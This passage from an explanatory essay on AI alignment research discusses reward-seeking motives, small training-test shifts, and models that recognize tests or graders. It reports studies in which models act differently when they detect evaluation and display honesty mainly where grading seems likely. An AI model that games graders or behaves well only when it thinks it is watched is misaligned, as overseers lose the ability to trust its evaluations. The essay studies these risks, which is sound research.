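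Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour because they lead to high reward, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason it gives is that inoculation prompting can make good motives score almost as well. The hypothesis about varied training also needs testing in large models, where motives are probably less separate than the strategies in the example.

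### Small shifts and recognizable tests

The changes between training and testing in these experiments were small compared with the change the argument concerns. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on medical conversations and tested on programming, while Li and colleagues trained on short conversations and tested with an email agent. People had written both sets of tests and understood the options available to the model. No model spent months building on its own discoveries or had a real chance to escape its developers' control.

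The o3 run comes closest to following a system as its capabilities grow. The system changed in the direction Soares and Yudkowsky would expect, but possibly for a different reason. The later copies were more capable, but they had also had more training with a grader. If that training caused the change, different rewards might have prevented it, whereas a change caused by growing capability itself would be harder to avoid.

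Models can also recognize that they are being tested. In describing its own searches for bad behaviour, Anthropic warns that a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues put their claims about graders into training documents partly because a capable model might see through the same claims in a prompt. Two examples support their concern. One model that read about a conflict between users and a grader sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

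Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models learn more about their own situation. They cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. They also describe a study in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to account for the possibility that the model recognized tests by using material from real conversations with users in 16 of their 53 tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so spotting artificial tests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, since they are less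 likely to tempt a model into misbehaving. The model may also have behaved better when it could tell it was being tested.

A reward-seeking model could also have produced much of the improvement. The trait training rewarded honesty and caution, so a model might have learned that graders reward those qualities and displayed them wherever grading seemed likely, including in programming tests unrelated to health. The control with general rewards doesn't rule this out, because it changed what a grader would reward. If the model did this, its knowledge of its graders, which is a capability, would have spread from health to programming.
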